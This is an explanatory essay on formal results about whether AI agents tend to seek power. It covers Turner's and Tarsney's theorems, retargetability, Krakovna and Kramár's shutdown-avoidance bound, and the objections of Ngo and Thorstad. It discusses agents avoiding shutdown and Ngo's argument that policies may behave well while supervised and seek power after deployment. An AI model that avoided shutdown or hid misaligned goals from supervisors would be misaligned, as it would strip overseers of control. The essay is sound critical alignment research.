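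This example also shows a gap in the 2021 theorem. As printed, the theorem's final clause implies that a spare option like this one tips at least one orbit strictly towards the larger set. In this example every orbit splits evenly, so the clause needs a further condition in stochastic environments. The gap does not affect the "at least half" guarantee or the n-to-1 bound.

Many pairs of positions satisfy none of the four relations, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking could determine which position is more attractive under the same assumptions. Suppose there are ten outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them and face equal chances of the other nine. Another lets it raise one outcome's probability to 3/12, with 1/12 for each of the rest. An agent that likes every outcome except one prefers the first position, which gives it an expected utility of 1 rather than 11/12.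 An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it 1/4 rather than 1/9. Which position is more attractive therefore depends on whether agents tend to be easy or hard to please, which Tarsney's assumptions don't specify.

The problem shrinks when an agent can gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Absolute power offers every lottery available from any other position, so no expected-utility maximiser ranks another position above it, and nearly absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney concludes that convergence is more predictive if future AI agents have a good chance of reaching such a position. It may be relatively uninformative about agents in a world of many competing powers, where seeking power is risky and closes off other attractive options.

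Turner and Tarsney both find stronger convergence when more power is available, but they measure different things. Turner's bound rises with the ratio between two sets of options, even if both are tiny parts of what is possible. If an agent can reach 100 of a million possible outcomes by surviving and only one by dying, the odds are 100 to 1 in favor of surviving, though the agent is far from absolute power. Tarsney's conclusion depends on how close an agent can come to controlling everything, and also covers what the agent would sacrifice and risk to get there. He gives no general formula for how much more likely an agent is to choose the position with more power, because that would require more precise assumptions about its goals.

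## From optimal policies to trained AI systems

Every agent discussed so far chooses optimally, which no trained AI system does. In 2021 Turner and colleagues left the step from optimal to learned policies for future work. Turner and Tadepalli began that work in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* by showing that the n-to-1 count does not depend on optimality.

### Retargetability

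They treat a decision procedure as a function. Its input is a parameter, such as a reward function. Its output is the probability that the agent ends up with an outcome in set A and the probability that it ends up with one in set B. A variant of the parameter favours whichever set gets the higher probability. The procedure is n-retargetable from A to B if, for every orbit, there are n rearrangements that meet three conditions:

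1. Each rearrangement turns every variant that favours A into one that favours B.
2. The procedure accepts the new variant as an input.
3. Two different rearrangements never produce the same variant, even from different starting variants.

Theorem 3.6 states that if a procedure is n-retargetable from A to B, then in every orbit at least n times as many variants favour B as favour A. The proof counts swapped variants as before, but assumes these conditions instead of optimality.

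Many procedures meet them. In the Pac-Man example, with rewards of 10, 5 and 0 for death, a cherry and an apple, a reward-minimising agent picks the outcome with the lowest reward. A Boltzmann chooser picks each outcome with probability proportional to e^(reward/T), where a higher temperature T makes its choices more random. A satisficer picks at random among the outcomes that are good enough, here those worth at least 3. Each row of the table covers two of the six variants.

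| Reward for death | Optimal | Reward-minimising | Boltzmann (T = 1) | Satisficing | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Death | Fruit | Death (99.3%) | Tie | Fruit (66.7%) |
| 5 | Fruit | Fruit | Fruit (99.3%) | Tie | Fruit (66.7%) |
| 0 | Fruit | Death | Fruit (over 99.9%) | Fruit | Fruit (66.7%) |
| **Variants favouring fruit and death** | 4 and 2 | 4 and 2 | 4 and 2 | 2 and 0 | 6 and 0 |

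The satisficer strictly favours fruit in only two of the six variants, but it still satisfies the 2-to-1 bound because the other four are ties. Turner and Tadepalli also prove a general version for any procedure whose choice probabilities depend only on the expected utilities of the available options. This version requires that the larger set contain n copies of the smaller and that each swap map the full set of options to itself.

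The last column shows a chooser that ignores rewards and picks one of the three outcomes at random. It favours fruit in all six variants, a more lopsided count than the optimal agent's. It also counts as retargetable, because it never favours death and so a swap has nothing to reverse. The formal term is therefore broader than its everyday meaning. It covers a procedure that nobody can steer, although it excludes one that always picks death.

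So the majority comes from the number of outcomes, not from intelligence. Ability matters because the chooser has to bring about the outcome it picks. Turner and Tadepalli point out that turning a steering wheel at random differs from driving to a random destination. In the candy environment, an agent that makes its first move at random waits half the time, while one that picks a random destination and goes there waits two-thirds of the time.

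### Leaving the first room in Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli apply these ideas to *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari adventure game in which the player avoids traps and collects treasure. Points are rare, so a learning algorithm gets little feedback. They reason about what various algorithms would do, but they trained no agents to check their conclusions.

The agent has five possible first moves: up, down, left, right and jump. If the parameter assigns a reward to each first move, at least four times as many variants favour one of the other four moves as favour going down. Turner and Tadepalli prove this even for a simple learner that tries moves over 100 trials, then settles on the one with the highest estimated reward. But if the agent will die unless it goes down the ladder, rewards for moves favour dying by 4 to 1, whereas most rewards for long-run outcomes favour going down and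 surviving. The prediction therefore depends on whether the parameter ranks moves or outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying than retargetability over outcomes, but also less useful in practice.

The outcome of interest is whether the agent leaves the first room within 1,000 steps. If a reward function can assign any number to any final screen, the reward functions that favor leaving outnumber those that favor staying by a large factor, because far more screens are reachable outside the room than inside it. But designers rarely write rewards that way. They usually build a reward function from a few features, and Turner had warned in July 2021 that rearranging such a function may produce one that the features cannot express.

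Turner and Tadepalli therefore also consider rewards that add up a fixed value for each key, sword, torch and amulet the agent holds at the end. The agent can get only a key if it stays in the first room, but if it leaves, it can finish with just a sword, just a torch or just an amulet. Swapping the key's value with each of the other three values gives a 3-to-1 bound in favour of leaving. If the agent could finish with only one item, there would be 24 ways to assign four different positive values, and the key would have the highest value in 6 of them and another item in the other 18. The true margin is wider because an agent that leaves can also finish with both a sword and a key, which beats a key alone whenever the sword has a positive value.

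The 3-to-1 bound is for an agent that maximises this reward perfectly. A learning algorithm also has to discover the items. DQN, an algorithm from 2015, scored zero in published tests on this game, so it never picked up the first key. It needs that key to leave the room, and all the other items are outside. DQN therefore receives zero reward and learns the same behaviour whatever values a designer gives the items, so changing those values can't retarget it to leave the room.

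Go-Explore, a later algorithm that returns to places it has already reached and explores from there, solved the game. Turner and Tadepalli think Go-Explore is probably retargetable, and they speculate that more impressive algorithms generally will be too. If so, the count would apply to more real systems as training methods improve.

### What reward does during training

In May 2023 Turner explained why he had added a disclaimer to *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*. His reasons were that reward functions are not goals, that real policies are not optimal, and that reward is usually used to update a network during training. He expected the post to harm readers' intuitions about alignment unless they had absorbed an argument he had published in 2022.

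That argument concerns policy-gradient methods, a common family of reinforcement learning algorithms. A network assigns probabilities to actions, the agent acts, and the algorithm adjusts the network so that actions followed by high reward become more likely in similar situations. The reward determines the adjustment, but the network need not represent the reward, let alone pursue it.

Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to it, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The robot may later learn what the button does. Seizing the button would bring more reward, but training has strengthened rubbish-handling, not button-seeking, so Turner sees no reason to expect the robot to seize it. Some algorithms provably converge on an optimal policy, but the proofs require conditions that real training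 does not meet, such as trying every action, which would soon destroy a real robot.

If Turner is right, the share of reward functions that make survival optimal is not the same as the share of trained agents that will try to survive. The theorem still holds for any agent that maximises a function over outcomes, however it was trained. Turner also thinks the theorems have interesting implications for goals that an agent uses in its own planning.

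Turner has since revised part of his 2022 argument. Language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so training could reinforce thoughts about reward from the start. He wrote in 2025 that he had not understood this earlier, and he now considers agents that pursue reward for its own sake more likely than he did before. He still denies that reward functions represent goals in realistic training.

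Retargetability fits this picture better than optimality does. The parameter can be the reward function that a designer uses in training, and the output can be the trained policy's behaviour, whether or not that policy cares about reward. Someone would still have to show that a real training process meets the three conditions. For advanced systems, Turner and Tadepalli offer only explicit speculation that different rewards would probably instil different internal goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities.

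### Ngo's objection to optimal policies

The AI researcher Richard Ngo had raised related doubts in an earlier online exchange with Turner. He argued that in anything like the real world, an optimal policy is impossibly complex and would take infinite computation to find. A human who was optimal by evolution's standard, he said, would probably be born knowing a vast amount, but we can learn nothing from that about how people actually behave. Ngo also said that he knew almost nothing about optimal play in the video game StarCraft, but could still make useful claims about AlphaStar, an AI system that plays it.

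Turner defended optimal agents as a simplified first model. To connect this model to real agents, he suggested that if people can see that most goals are better served by avoiding shutdown, a superintelligent agent can see it too, even if it is not perfectly optimal.

This reasoning applies only to agents that choose by comparing outcomes, and Ngo questioned whether training would produce such agents. Perhaps neural networks easily learn to follow rules but struggle to learn to plan. Agents trained on almost any reward function might then perform well without developing any common instrumental goals. Turner later wrote that Ngo had been "very right" about optimal policies and that his own work had much less impact because he hadn't listened.

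In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), Ngo argued that highly capable policies will probably develop broad, misaligned goals, many of which would give them reasons to seek power. These policies would behave well while they expected supervisors to penalise bad behaviour, and seek power more directly after deployment. This argument depends on how policies learn goals during training, so counting reward functions cannot establish it.

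### From a share of variants to a probability

Even if a trained agent does pursue a goal over outcomes, some variants may be more likely than others, as the 2021 paper acknowledged. If no variant in an orbit is more than r times as likely as any other, the odds that the agent's goal favours the larger set over the smaller are at least n/r to 1. With n = 100 and r = 10, they are at least 10 to 1. With r = 1,000, the guaranteed odds are only 1 to 10, so the smaller set could easily be the more likely choice. The guarantee therefore weakens if design and training concentrate probability on a few variants faster than extra options increase the number of others, and the theorem does not model this.

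In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad objects to counting how many permutations of an agent's goals favor seeking power. His objection, which he calls the "motivational inertness" of rearranged goals, is that an agent acts on the values it has and not on permutations of them. The count could still matter if the agent might easily have ended up with one of those permutations, but he doubts this. For example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a possible set of values, but not one he could easily have had.

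Thorstad then adds blackmail at −150 and murder at −500. There are now 24 ways to assign the four values to the options, and 18 of them make some crime the best option, which matches the 3-to-1 bound. But nobody would conclude from this that Thorstad had a 75% chance of becoming a criminal. He thinks the same reasoning applies to a superintelligent agent, which he expects would need far less than perfect training to learn that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity.

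The example is a convincing objection to treating the count as a forecast. Thorstad's optimism about training needs separate support, and some of his evidence for it is weak. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model can recognise a terrible plan when someone describes it, but it is weaker evidence about the goals an agent would pursue over a long task.

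### How much power an agent would seek

Thorstad also separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often run together:

- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents would pursue power.
- They would pursue so much that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

He thinks the case for existential risk needs the last claim. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

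The n-to-1 bound does not establish that claim, because it does not determine which option in the larger set is best. If the larger set is "stay on", it includes staying on to make tea and staying on to take over the world. Thorstad adds that resistance to shutdown mostly matters later in the argument. It would help explain why people could not stop an agent that was already trying to disempower them, but not why the agent would try. Tarsney, whose theorems rank power without counting states, says in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) that he is not defending the whole argument that power-seeking makes advanced AI catastrophically risky.

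A defender of the theorem could reply that scruples like Thorstad's are part of a goal. In a reward function, they would appear as low rewards for outcomes in which people get hurt, and most rearrangements of the rewards would move those low rewards elsewhere. But this reply works only if the rearrangements are goals that an agent might realistically have, and someone who raises the motivational inertness objection would reject that assumption.

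In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses standard decision theory to work out what an agent would choose if its desires really were random. He finds a bias towards preserving the agent's current desires, as Bostrom predicted. He also finds biases towards choices that leave less to chance and choices that allow more options later.

The last two biases can conflict. In an online comment about a draft of his paper, Gallow explained that an early move that opens up more later choices belongs to more possible plans, which favours it, but those plans are also less predictable, which counts against it. He had "no idea" which bias would be stronger in a given case. This conflict does not show up in the candy environment because its outcomes are certain. According to Thorstad, Gallow also argues that disempowering humans might not preserve options, since it could leave an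 agent with fewer others to interact with.

### Counting only goals that fit the training

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár of DeepMind address the problem of unrealistic variants by counting only the goals in the "training-compatible goal set". These are the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour during training was optimal, whether or not they match the reward function the designers used.

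In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fitted the agent's behaviour. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

In Krakovna and Kramár's theorem, a trained agent reaches a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. They assume that it can no longer reach any state it visited in training. The proof then has three steps:

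1. Training gave no rewards in the new states, so rearranging their rewards leaves a goal inside the compatible set.
2. In this model the agent collects the shutdown reward once, but it can collect a reward repeatedly in any state that it can keep revisiting. If shutdown is optimal, its reward must therefore be higher than the reward for each such state, provided the agent cares enough about the future.
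3. Swapping the shutdown reward with the reward for one of those states makes carrying on optimal. With n such states there are n swaps, and theorem 3.6 gives the n-to-1 bound.

They conclude that the agent avoids shutdown for at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals. More states qualify as the discount rate γ approaches 1. If the agent can stay in a state forever but reaches it one step later than it could have shut down, the state qualifies when γ is above 0.5. If reaching it takes ten extra steps, γ must be above about 0.84.

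The first step needs more care than the paper gives it. Suppose some action the agent never took in training would have led to the new states. Moving a large reward to those states could make that action better than what the agent did, in which case the rearranged goal would no longer fit the agent's behavior in training. The step is valid if the new states are unreachable from the training states, or if "optimal" takes only the training states into account.

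The theorem answers part of Thorstad's objection because it excludes every variant that conflicts with the agent's training. But it assumes that the agent's goal is drawn uniformly at random from the remaining variants, and that the agent pursues this goal optimally in the new situation. Krakovna and Kramár call the random draw a simplification and list it among the assumptions future work should examine.

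CoinRun gives a reason to doubt that training leaves agents with arbitrary values in unfamiliar situations. The agent carried over a simple pattern from the levels it knew to the ones it didn't. If other agents generalise in the same way, their response to shutdown will depend on what shutdown resembles in their training, and adding more states that they can reach only by avoiding shutdown may make little difference.

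Krakovna and Kramár proved their result but did not train an agent to test it. A direct test would keep an agent's training fixed, vary how many options it would lose by shutting down, and measure whether it avoids shutdown more often as that number grows.
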